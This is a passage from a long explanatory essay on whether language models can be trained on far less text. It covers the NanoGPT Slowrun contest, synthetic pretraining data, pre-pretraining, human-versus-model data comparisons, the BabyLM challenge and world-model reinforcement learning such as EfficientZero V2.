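A public contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), has pushed this approach further. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main track has hardly any limit on computation. On 19 March 2026, three weeks after the first entry, Q Labs announced that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text.

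Besides averaging and heavy weight decay, the models used looping, which runs some of a network's middle layers several times before continuing to the last ones. This adds computation per token without adding parameters that could memorise the text.

The contest's published run times allow an estimate of the extra computation. In an hour, one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors can make about 100 ordinary passes over the 100 million tokens, or one every 36 seconds. At that rate, one pass over a billion tokens would take six minutes with a model of the same size, or an hour with a model ten times larger. The tenfold result took about 44 hours on two such machines, or 88 machine-hours, which is roughly 90 to 900 times the computation needed to train on ten times as much text. At the contest's prices, that is about $1,350 instead of $1.50 to $15.

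*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) raised the gain to 12.9. Its method gets many models out of a few training runs. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate (the size of the training updates) and saves a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Each new copy learns from both the text and the previous copy's predictions. The method then weights each copy by how much it improves the group's predictions on a small sample of held-back text. The largest weights often go to copies that are mediocre alone but correct the others' mistakes.

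The contest measures gains against a reference curve for ordinary models, which has a loss of 3.0026 at 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 at 1.4 billion. Mandal and colleagues' loss of 2.987 is about 44% of the way between those two losses, which corresponds to 1.287 billion tokens, or 12.9 times the 100 million they used.

The same calculation shows how much simpler methods contribute:

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Gain over the reference |
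|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, 4 epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight models, 32 epochs each | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs in total | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 epochs in total | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A single pass already counts as a 2.3-fold gain because the reference models learn poorly from so little text. Four ordinary epochs raise the gain to 4.0-fold, so the ensembles and hundreds of epochs account for roughly a further threefold gain. Kim and colleagues' figure of 5.17 is a stricter measure because their baseline already repeated the text.

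The curve is also fairly flat here. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion tokens lowers the reference loss by only 0.08, so a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. But benchmark scores support the result. Averaged over three simple tests, Mandal and colleagues' largest group matched a reference model trained on 16 times as much text. The group was still weak by current standards and answered only 49% of the questions correctly on an easy science test.

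*Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends much the same method beyond language to chemical formulas, DNA and crystal structures. Its models matched ordinary ones trained on up to 56 times as many unique tokens for molecules, and up to 24 times as many for DNA and crystals. New data in these fields can require laboratory work or hours on a supercomputer, so the extra computation may be well worthwhile.

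### Writing new text from old

A developer can have a model rewrite a document, for example as a dialogue or a set of questions and answers, instead of repeating it during training. The new version states the same facts in different words, which makes it harder for the model being trained to memorise the wording alone. This can replace large-scale training data only if the rewriting model did not itself need such data to learn to write.

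A stronger teacher model trained on a larger corpus can write text that adds knowledge the original documents lack. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where such text was up to seven times as effective as real text, but adds that the student's performance soon levels off near the teacher's. As with the synthetic mathematics in the *K2-Horizon* corpus, the saving depends on a large corpus that somebody else has already collected.

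Yang and colleagues avoided this by having a model write new documents using only what it could learn from its own corpus:

1. They searched the corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method.
2. They took a model already pretrained on the corpus and trained it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. They gave this model documents from the corpus and had it write new related ones, then pretrained a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

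Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between them. The synthetic documents express some of those connections in a form a model can learn from. They also go beyond paraphrase, usually containing new text about the original's central idea.

The experiments used models with 3 billion parameters in two settings. The smaller setting used 10 billion unique tokens and 200 billion training tokens in total, while the larger used 50 billion and a trillion. The comparison model was trained on the same total number of tokens by repeating the real text 20 times. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the method closed up to 60% of the gap between this model and one with access to 20 times more unique text.

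Getting 60% of the improvement takes less than 60% of the extra text. If every doubling of the data helped equally, it would take about six times as much unique text (20^0.6). Generating the documents also takes computation that the matched training runs don't include. But the result is good evidence that ordinary pretraining leaves useful information in a corpus unused, and it comes from a much larger test than the Slowrun.

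### When model output helps and when it harms

Kim and colleagues found that a new 300-million-parameter model could outperform its teacher, even though the teacher was the same size and had seen the same text. The student's loss was about 3.43, which matches the estimated lowest loss possible for a single model of any size trained on the real text alone.

The teacher can make the existing information easier to learn, though it cannot add facts about the world. The corpus gives only the word that came next, such as "lamp", while a teacher's full prediction might also give "lantern" a high probability and "lawyer" almost none. When Mandal and colleagues stopped training their models on earlier copies' predictions, the loss of the whole group rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

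Training on model output can also make models worse, a problem called model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million. If a model reproduces that frequency exactly and writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none will contain the fact. A new model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and neither could any later model trained on the new one's output. Over several generations, rare material disappears and errors accumulate.

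Keeping the original text in the mixture reduces this risk, since each new model can still learn the rare fact from the source. Kim and colleagues credit this mixing with preventing collapse in their experiments. They trained only one student generation, though, so the results don't show what would happen after many.

### Training first on artificial patterns

A more radical idea is to train a model first on data unrelated to language, a stage researchers call pre-pretraining. Developers could produce unlimited amounts of this data, and the model might learn general skills from it, such as tracking a hidden rule, before training on any text.

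In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of changing symbols. In a cellular automaton, every square changes at each step by the same rule, based on the squares around it. They used small random neural networks as the rules, ran each one for a number of steps, and kept the more complex results. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier ones. Training on 164 million tokens of these grids improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster, in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. Starting with the grids also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

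Later work makes this look much less promising. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the gain, 5.4%, with the original settings. They then drew the initial random values that represent tokens from a much narrower range. Both kinds of model improved, but the ordinary one improved more and the gap closed. Training on the artificial grids had apparently been compensating for poor initial values.

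Stern and colleagues also compared methods with the same total computation, tuning the model size separately for each. They tested the grids, sequences of nested brackets, an artificial name-lookup task, and computer code. None of them beat using all the computation on ordinary text. With only 100 million tokens of ordinary text available, repeating it gave a lower loss than using 1%, 5% or 10% of the computation on artificial data. The result was the same when they trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens.

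Extra training on the grids and brackets did help when the amount of text was fixed at 50 million or 100 million tokens, but the advantage was gone at a billion. Models forgot most of what they had learned from this artificial data once they started training on language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

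*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the approach in several languages, including Czech and Albanian, and found that the same setup could save tokens in one run and waste them in another. The results also varied with the tokenizer. Stern and colleagues mention larger experiments by another team that found gains on benchmarks, though not in loss, so the question isn't entirely settled. For now there is little reason to think that artificial patterns can replace much of the text used to train a language model. TabPFN differs in that its artificial tables closely resemble the real tables it has to predict.

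### Choosing which text to keep

Developers can discard some text with little loss. Removing duplicates is safest, because the information remains elsewhere in the corpus. Yang and colleagues started from a public corpus of 4 trillion tokens, about 80% of which were duplicates. Removing low-quality pages can also help, as Patel and Han found when they compared corpora from different years.

The trade-off is that a stricter filter leaves less unique text to train on. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text and wants to train on 10 trillion. The effective-data formula, again with R* at 15, gives the cost of making up the difference by repetition:

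| Share kept | Epochs needed | Value compared with fresh text of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | 78% |
| 1% | 100 | 16% |

Keeping only the best quarter of the text is a good choice if it is even slightly better than the rest. Keeping only the best 1% would require an enormous improvement in quality, larger than the formula predicts because the formula ignores overfitting.

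A developer training on only 100 billion tokens could keep the best 1% of a 10-trillion-token pool without repeating anything, but a larger run would have to repeat the filtered text. A filter that works very well in a small experiment can therefore be harmful in a large one.

Filtering also puts rare facts at greater risk than general skills. If a filter removes the only three pages about a small museum, the model can't learn anything about that museum, but it could still score very well on general benchmarks, so the loss could go unnoticed.

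### Whether the gains hold for frontier models

Repeating text is the best-supported way to train on less of it, and also the one that adds the least computation. Training for four epochs takes no more computation than training once on four times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition with models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion training tokens. However, some developers already get much of this saving. Yang and colleagues note that high-quality documents may appear as many as 30 times in a training run, while poorer ones appear once.

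The larger gains come from far smaller corpora. The Slowrun uses 100 million tokens, Baron and colleagues used at most 400 million, and Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion in their pretraining experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus of 33 trillion tokens is about 20,000 times the size of the largest of these.

Kim and colleagues do have an argument that the gain should persist. Suppose the standard method's loss is E + A₁/D^α and the new method's is E + A₂/D^α. Setting the two losses equal gives:

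gain = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

The gain is the same however much data is used, provided the curves have the same exponent and the same *E*. The fitted curves roughly do, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and values of *E* between 1.89 and 1.96.

That range for *E* is too wide for such a long extrapolation. At 200 million tokens, the new method's estimated loss is about 1.2 above *E*, so an error of 0.07 hardly matters. At 33 trillion tokens, the loss on the same curves would be only 0.07 to 0.08 above *E*, so the same error could remove nearly all of the apparent gain or make it look far larger than it is.

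Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extrapolate even further. They apply Baron and colleagues' law to a 5-trillion-token corpus and 10^29 operations of computation, and calculate that one should train a group of models with about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule would give. The corpus is 12,500 times larger than any used to fit the law, and the computation is at least a thousand times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Their calculation may help researchers decide what to test next, but it isn't evidence that the gain exists at that scale.

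Cost is a further obstacle. If a tenfold saving in data took at least 90 times the computation, a training run that now costs $300 million would cost at least $27 billion. A developer would pay that only if more text were unavailable at almost any price. Smaller savings in data should be much cheaper, and distillation can keep the finished model affordable to run. But even if the full 12.9-fold gain carried over to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its developers would still need about 2.6 trillion tokens.

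## How much data people and models learn from

Even 2.6 trillion tokens is 13,000 times as much language as a person takes in while growing up. People are therefore the main evidence that a capable mind doesn't need an internet-scale corpus.

Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, which gives 200 million words. Patel calls this 200 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token it would be nearer 270 million, but the hourly rate is a guess anyway, so the difference hardly matters. The choice of model matters much more:

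| Corpus | Tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1,500 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| A small frontier corpus | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 165,000 |
| A very large frontier corpus | 100 trillion | 500,000 |

Patel says models learn from close to a million times as much data as people do. That would require a training corpus of 200 trillion tokens, which is possible for the leading closed models but high. A safer estimate is 50,000 to several hundred thousand times as much.

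Reading doesn't change this total much. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads 11 million words a year, so ten years of it would still leave the total below 400 million tokens. Small children have encountered far less language. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports an estimate by Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, that toddlers start to produce sentences after 10 million to 30 million words.

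So people do learn without reading trillions of words, and the argument for doing without large-scale training data is based on a true premise. But people may still get equivalent information in other ways, and there are several possibilities.

### Evolution

One reply is that evolution has done people's pretraining, so a baby is more like a pretrained model than a randomly initialized one. The size of the genome limits how literally this can be true. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs has four possibilities and so holds at most two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, in total. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte for each base pair.) A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough estimate for frontier models, takes up 5 to 10 terabytes at one or two bytes per parameter.

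The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is 25,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. The genome therefore can't list the strength of each connection, and most of what the brain stores must come from experience.

But a good design takes up little space, so the genome could specify the layout of the brain, the rules by which synapses change, and what a baby finds rewarding or interesting. Patel mentions the researcher Adam Marblestone's view that the brain's loss functions, which determine what it learns to predict or pursue, were evolution's more important discovery. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the researchers behind Bayesian Program Learning, says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that "humans are intelligent from the start" and build on simple abilities to reach more complex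 ones. In Tenenbaum's handwriting model, a few assumptions about pen strokes replaced a good deal of training data.

Solomonoff's ideal learner gives a rough limit on how much the information in the genome could help a learner. Starting without the genome would increase its total prediction error, measured in bits, by at most the size of the genome, about 6 billion bits, plus the bits needed to describe how cells read it. If lacking the genome added one bit of error per token, the learner would catch up after about 6 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus.

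Real models are far from ideal learners. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, needed to see a fact hundreds of times to store it well. Measured by how much data such models need, evolution could have saved people much more than 6 billion tokens' worth of learning. But much of that saving would reflect how inefficiently the models learn, and it would not mean that the genome contains anything like a corpus.

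### The senses

Children also see, hear, touch and move. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered over a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data, assuming that 2 million nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours.

The rate per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre instead of 10 bytes. Both eyes see much the same scene, so suppose the second adds only 20%. Over 200 million waking seconds, roughly the first 12 years of life, the total is:

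12 million bits per second × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits = 300 terabytes

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes if each token is stored as a two-byte number, and about twice that as plain text. By this count, a 12-year-old has received more data than a frontier language model.

Much of the retina's output is repetitive, though. An hour in the same room counts as about 5 gigabytes at this rate, even if hardly anything changes. Patel instead estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, DeepSeek's corpus is only about 100 to 3,000 times as large. The two estimates differ on which learner receives more because nobody knows how much of the retina's output is useful for learning.

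Patel replies that people who cannot see or hear have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If vision supplies 99% of sensory data, a plausible but contested figure, a child born blind has received about 3 terabytes by the age of 12, far less than the text corpus. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less than 200 million tokens of language. People born deafblind would be a more extreme test, but there is less evidence about them because the condition is rare and its causes often affect the brain as well.

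This is a good reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains people's abilities. The senses may still matter, because a blind child still explores, handles objects and gets responses from other people. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, child language researcher Caroline Rowland emphasises that children learn actively, get coordinated cues from several senses, and create new opportunities to learn as they explore. A child can learn what a cup is by picking one up and dropping it, while a language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

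### Earlier experience

Many striking comparisons between people and models concern a single task. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, for example, first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of play if each game lasts ten minutes, and then played against itself for far longer. A person can become competitive in less than a year, but people already know a great deal that is useful in a new game.

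Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They designed a simple platform game and then removed familiar cues in different versions:

- Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects such as keys and spikes.
- Extra blocks made it unclear which objects mattered.
- A textured background hid which surfaces and ladders the player could use.
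- Things that worked the same way no longer looked alike.
- The whole game was on its side, so gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction.

Several of these changes slowed players considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising what had worked.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version. Removing the meaning of objects made little difference, because the program started without the knowledge that keys open doors or that spikes are dangerous. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

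Even in the hardest version, people kept some advantages, such as knowing that objects persist and having long practice at steering things around a screen. The experiment is good evidence that much of people's speed on a new task comes from prior knowledge. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours likewise draws on 16 years of watching things move.

Earlier experience doesn't reduce the lifetime ratio, however. Whatever a player knows about ladders came either from the genome or from the same 18 years in which the player heard 200 million tokens. Earlier experience can explain why people need so few examples of a new task, but not how they became so capable with so little language in total.

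### Brain size

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain may be larger than any current model. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain's 150 trillion synapses are 30 times Patel's estimate of 5 trillion parameters. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, giving a compute-optimal model 30 times as many parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 4.5, and unlimited parameters would cut it only by a factor of seven or eight. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

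Equating synapses with parameters is a rough convention. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. That suggests a neuron does more than a unit in an artificial network, so the brain could be equivalent to a model with more parameters than the brain has synapses. But they didn't test how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network, and some of the neuron's complexity may serve no purpose. Similarly, an engineer's model of a transistor can have 22 parameters, although a computer uses the transistor only as a switch.

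The synapse count may also be too generous. An image network can apply the same edge detector everywhere in a picture, while the visual cortex needs separate copies for different parts of the visual field. Many synapses control breathing, balance and movement, which a language model doesn't have to do.

The number of parameters assumed per synapse has only a modest effect on the saving, because the formula gives small returns from additional size. If each synapse were equivalent to ten parameters, the saving would rise from about 4.5-fold to just under 6-fold. A much larger saving would require the brain to learn in a way the formula doesn't describe.

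### What the extra text buys

All these ratios compare amounts of data without controlling for differences in ability. A frontier model learns dozens of languages and something about most academic subjects, which no person does, and it needs some of its corpus to learn that much.

Loss is also an awkward standard for comparing people with models. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's site points out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. The Chinchilla formula can estimate how much text a model needs to reach a certain loss, but people never reach that loss, so the formula doesn't give the amount needed to match a person. If a model could have human abilities at a much higher loss, the fair comparison might be with a corpus of billions of tokens instead of trillions.

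The same reader suggests that models are already more efficient than people at learning a language from a prompt. The Kalamang experiments support this only weakly, since none of the models clearly beat the person who had studied the same book. But the general objection is fair, and one way to address it is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

### The BabyLM challenge

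Researchers have run such a test, the BabyLM challenge, every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The call for the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), describes these as human-sized amounts of data. The organisers estimate that Chinchilla's corpus had well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

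Entrants can build their own corpus or use the one the organisers provide. The 100-million-word version of the organisers' corpus for 2025 had about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. The rest was mostly adult conversation.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". (Super)GLUE tests language understanding, including whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants fine-tune their models for the (Super)GLUE tasks. In the first round, MSGS also tested whether a model generalises from grammar or from superficial features, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the".

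*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports the first round's results alongside those of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as much text as the Strict limit:

| Model | Text | BLiMP | (Super)GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
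| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The overall score also includes an extra set of grammar and dialogue questions. The winner, ELC-BERT, learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Each of its layers could use the outputs of all earlier layers.

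ELC-BERT's grammar score is impressive. The best entry on BLiMP was only about three percentage points below people, and the organisers think the test measures real grammatical knowledge. ELC-BERT's overall win over Llama 2 is less meaningful because it depends on MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total. Llama 2 did better on language understanding, even though it was prompted rather than fine-tuned for those questions. The organisers had also removed questions with words that were rare or absent in the 10-million-word corpus, so Llama 2's larger vocabulary gave it no advantage.

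ELC-BERT also had far more exposure to language than a person gets. Its developers trained it for over 450 epochs on the larger corpus, or 45 billion words in total, about 225 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. On the smaller corpus they used over 2,000 epochs. The model shows that 100 million words of text contain enough information to learn most of English grammar, but it needed hundreds of passes through the text.

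### Later rounds

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the second round, in which entrants could also train on images with text. The winning text model, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. More passes over the training data again improved the results, so in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten. They considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and wanted teams with modest computing resources to have a fair chance.

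*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the limit applies to how much data a model sees, not to how much computation it uses. An entrant can still use a larger network or run each token through the same layers several times.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entry on the language tasks scored 58.3 when trained on a 10-million-word dataset. During training, words it predicted poorly were hidden more often than easy ones. The best GPT-BERT baseline, which the organisers retrained under the challenge's new limit, scored 57.3. With 100 million words, the same kind of baseline scored 63.0, and no entry beat it. The winning entry at that size, which was trained to restore text with varying amounts hidden, scored 58.4.

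Ten times as much text therefore raised the GPT-BERT score by under six points. This is weak evidence that data matter little, because the tests concentrate on skills a model can learn from a small corpus and don't include tasks such as writing a contract or explaining a disease.

Changes to the training objective or the network usually worked best. Presenting simple text before difficult text was the most popular approach but less effective. Charpentier and colleagues found it more promising to choose training examples based on the model's own uncertainty. Small choices could also matter a lot. In one entry, splitting words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, improved the model's tracking of objects by about 40%.

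A new track in 2025 let models learn from a teacher model. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and its teacher, a Llama model, graded them for readability, coherence and creativity. The winner's language score of 54.4 was below the best text-only results, and the approach relies on a teacher trained on trillions of tokens.

The 2026 rules allow feedback from teachers in the main tracks, which makes the challenge a less direct test of learning from human amounts of text alone. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026. An automated research system at Zhejiang University developed it. The system rewrote some passages more compactly and hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so the model had to use information from earlier in the text. The model scored 42.25 overall,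 and the best outside entry scored 41.80. The overall score is an average of nine measures, two of which assess how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's.

### What BabyLM models can't do

The overall scores don't show how much performance differs between skills. The ten models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, and between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where random guessing would give 37.5. They scored between 17 and 29 on questions that require tracking objects, such as which box holds a ball after several moves. Guessing would give 20 on the 2025 version of that test, which has five possible answers per question.

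BabyLM models are also poor at inferring what people mean when it differs from what they literally say. One study in the 2025 workshop tested whether models recognise conversational failures, such as giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still did much worse than children.

These models are also poor at few-shot learning. In the first round, the organisers tried to test language understanding with examples in the prompt, and their baseline models often did no better than chance. The organisers reconsidered this approach in 2025 and concluded that there was too little data for robust in-context learning. Ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens.

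Xie and colleagues showed that small artificial corpora can produce in-context learning, so a large corpus isn't strictly necessary for it. But with current methods, a model trained on only as much ordinary English as a person learns from lacks much of the few-shot ability that made large-scale training data seem unnecessary.

BabyLM's best results are in recognising good English, which is easier than producing it. Frank told MIT Technology Review that training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins). Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) conclude that a human-sized corpus is enough for models to learn robust linguistic generalisations, though models don't yet learn them in a way that people plausibly could.

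### Learning from a child's own experience

Text leaves out most of what a child experiences, so other researchers have trained models on video from children's head-mounted cameras. Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one child, with transcripts of what people said. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports that the speech came to about 250,000 words and that the network had no built-in knowledge of language.

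The model learned to associate words with the images that accompanied them. Given a word such as "ball", it chose the matching picture from four options 61.6% of the time, according to Inquirer's *AI learns vocabulary from baby with a webcam*. Guessing would give 25%. It also recognised some objects in pictures from outside the child's footage. This is an achievement for so little data, but the main test used only simple words and images from the training footage.

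In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), from Meta, Stanford and other institutions, ran a larger and more demanding test. They used BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from children aged 6 to 30 months, to train two kinds of model from scratch. One learned to give matching images and sentences similar embeddings, and the other learned to caption images.

The models then had to match words and sentences to pictures in about 3,700 trials, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers took the vocabulary for each test from the model's own training data, so no model faced words it had never encountered. For comparison, they trained the same models on similar amounts of other material:

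| Training data | Alignment | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Models trained at web scale scored between 79% and 93%. The alignment column measures how closely speech corresponds to what is in view. The researchers scored the similarity of each image to its own sentence and to a random one, then measured how much the two sets of scores differed. Alignment is close to zero for the children's video because people often talk about things that are out of sight, such as lunch or what happened yesterday.

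Lin and colleagues tested whether poor alignment causes the failure by shuffling the photograph captions. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when they shuffled three quarters of the captions, and to 48.8% when they shuffled all of them. This is strong evidence that alignment matters. The model still did fairly well with only a quarter of the captions right, so it can tolerate many mismatched pairs if the others are very clear.

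The individual parts learned much more from the children's recordings. A text model trained only on the transcripts scored 72.4% on language tests where guessing gives 50%. A vision model trained only on the images scored 50.9 on object recognition, where guessing gives about 2 and a similar model trained on far more images scored 76.3. Most of the difficulty was in connecting words to the things they refer to. Training the two models together did not help the text model and made both somewhat worse in several cases.

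Children evidently make that connection with cues these models don't use. A child can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger, remember what someone mentioned a minute ago, and find out what an object does by handling it. Lin and colleagues suggest building such abilities into future models. Frank, who worked on the study, has tested a different type of model on similar footage that learned considerably more about how objects move and affect one another.

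The comparison with children is still not quite equal, because the models had less to learn from. The 863 hours of footage are about 5% of the 16,000 hours that, by LeCun's figure, a child has been awake by age four, and they came from 31 children. The cameras also didn't record touch, the children's intentions or exactly where they were looking. Poor results from this footage show that current methods don't learn language from it the way children learn from their lives, but the cause could be a weak algorithm or missing data.

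### How much of the gap remains

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training corpus contains about 165,000 times as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime. If using 30 times as many parameters reduced the data needed by a factor of 4.5, and the best Slowrun method reduced it by a further factor of 12.9, the ratio would fall to about 2,800. If frontier models have also trained on as much excess data as Patel and Han estimate, unlimited parameters could reduce the data needed by a factor of about 160 instead of 4.5. Combined with the Slowrun method, that would leave a ratio of about 80.

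Both results are optimistic. The Slowrun's gains come partly from very large groups of models, so multiplying those gains by a separate saving for size counts some of the benefit twice. Also, nobody has shown the gains on trillions of tokens.

Evolution and sensory experience would have to explain the remaining gap between the data people and models learn from, and their contributions are the hardest to measure. Counting sensory experience in tokens could close most or all of that remaining gap, but the abilities of people born blind make it doubtful that all those tokens are as useful as text. The genome is too small to store the contents of a training corpus, but nobody knows how much data a better innate design could save.

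Opinions differ mainly on this last point. Patel thinks the gap is far too large for size or sensory data to explain, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a very different algorithm to close it. Others think most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons, and that familiar methods with more computation could close much of the rest. BabyLM supports the second view for grammar, since a human amount of text is nearly enough to learn it. But its models are still far behind children in physical common sense, conversation and learning from a few examples.

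## Whether a new learning algorithm could remove the need for large corpora

People become generally capable with a tiny fraction of the text that language models train on. If much of that difference comes from how the brain learns, a better algorithm could reduce the text needed for training far more than using larger models or repeating text can. The best existing candidate for such an algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, where several systems learn a simulator of their surroundings, called a world model, and do most of their practice inside it.

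### Practising in imagination

The reinforcement learning that developers usually apply to language models learns only from real attempts at a task. A system with a world model also learns from imagined ones:

1. It acts in the real game and records what happens.
2. It trains the world model to predict what follows each action.
3. It tries out many sequences of actions inside the world model and learns which ones lead to high scores.
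4. It returns to the real game with a better strategy, which takes it into new situations, and records those too.

A player who has fallen into one pit can use a simulator to practice approaching it from every direction without falling in again. This works only if the simulator is accurate, because a player who practices with harmless pits will learn to jump into them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe one of the most data-efficient systems of this kind. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, called the state. A second network, *G*, is the world model:

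(next state, reward) = G(state, action)

One further network suggests actions, and another estimates how many points will follow from a given state. Before each move in an Atari game, the program takes up to eight candidate actions, runs 16 short simulations with *G*, and picks the action that does best in them. It then trains the suggestion network to propose that kind of action straight away.

EfficientZero V2 also learns more from its old records. The results in them came from an earlier, weaker strategy, so the program runs new simulations from the stored screens to estimate how well its current strategy would do. When the researchers replaced these estimates with ones from a conventional method, the score on the game Asterix fell from 61,810 to 26,023.

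### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of data efficiency in games, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers compare scores across games by setting random play to 0 and a human reference player to 1:

normalised score = (system − random play) / (person − random play)

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
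| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 over the 26 games, with a median of 1.29. The average somewhat overstates its typical performance, because Breakout and Demon Attack together contribute about 1.0 of the 2.43. The system scored below the human reference on 11 games: Alien, Amidar, BattleZone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms Pacman, Private Eye and Seaquest. On all of these except Chopper Command and Kangaroo, every other system in the comparison also scored below the human reference.

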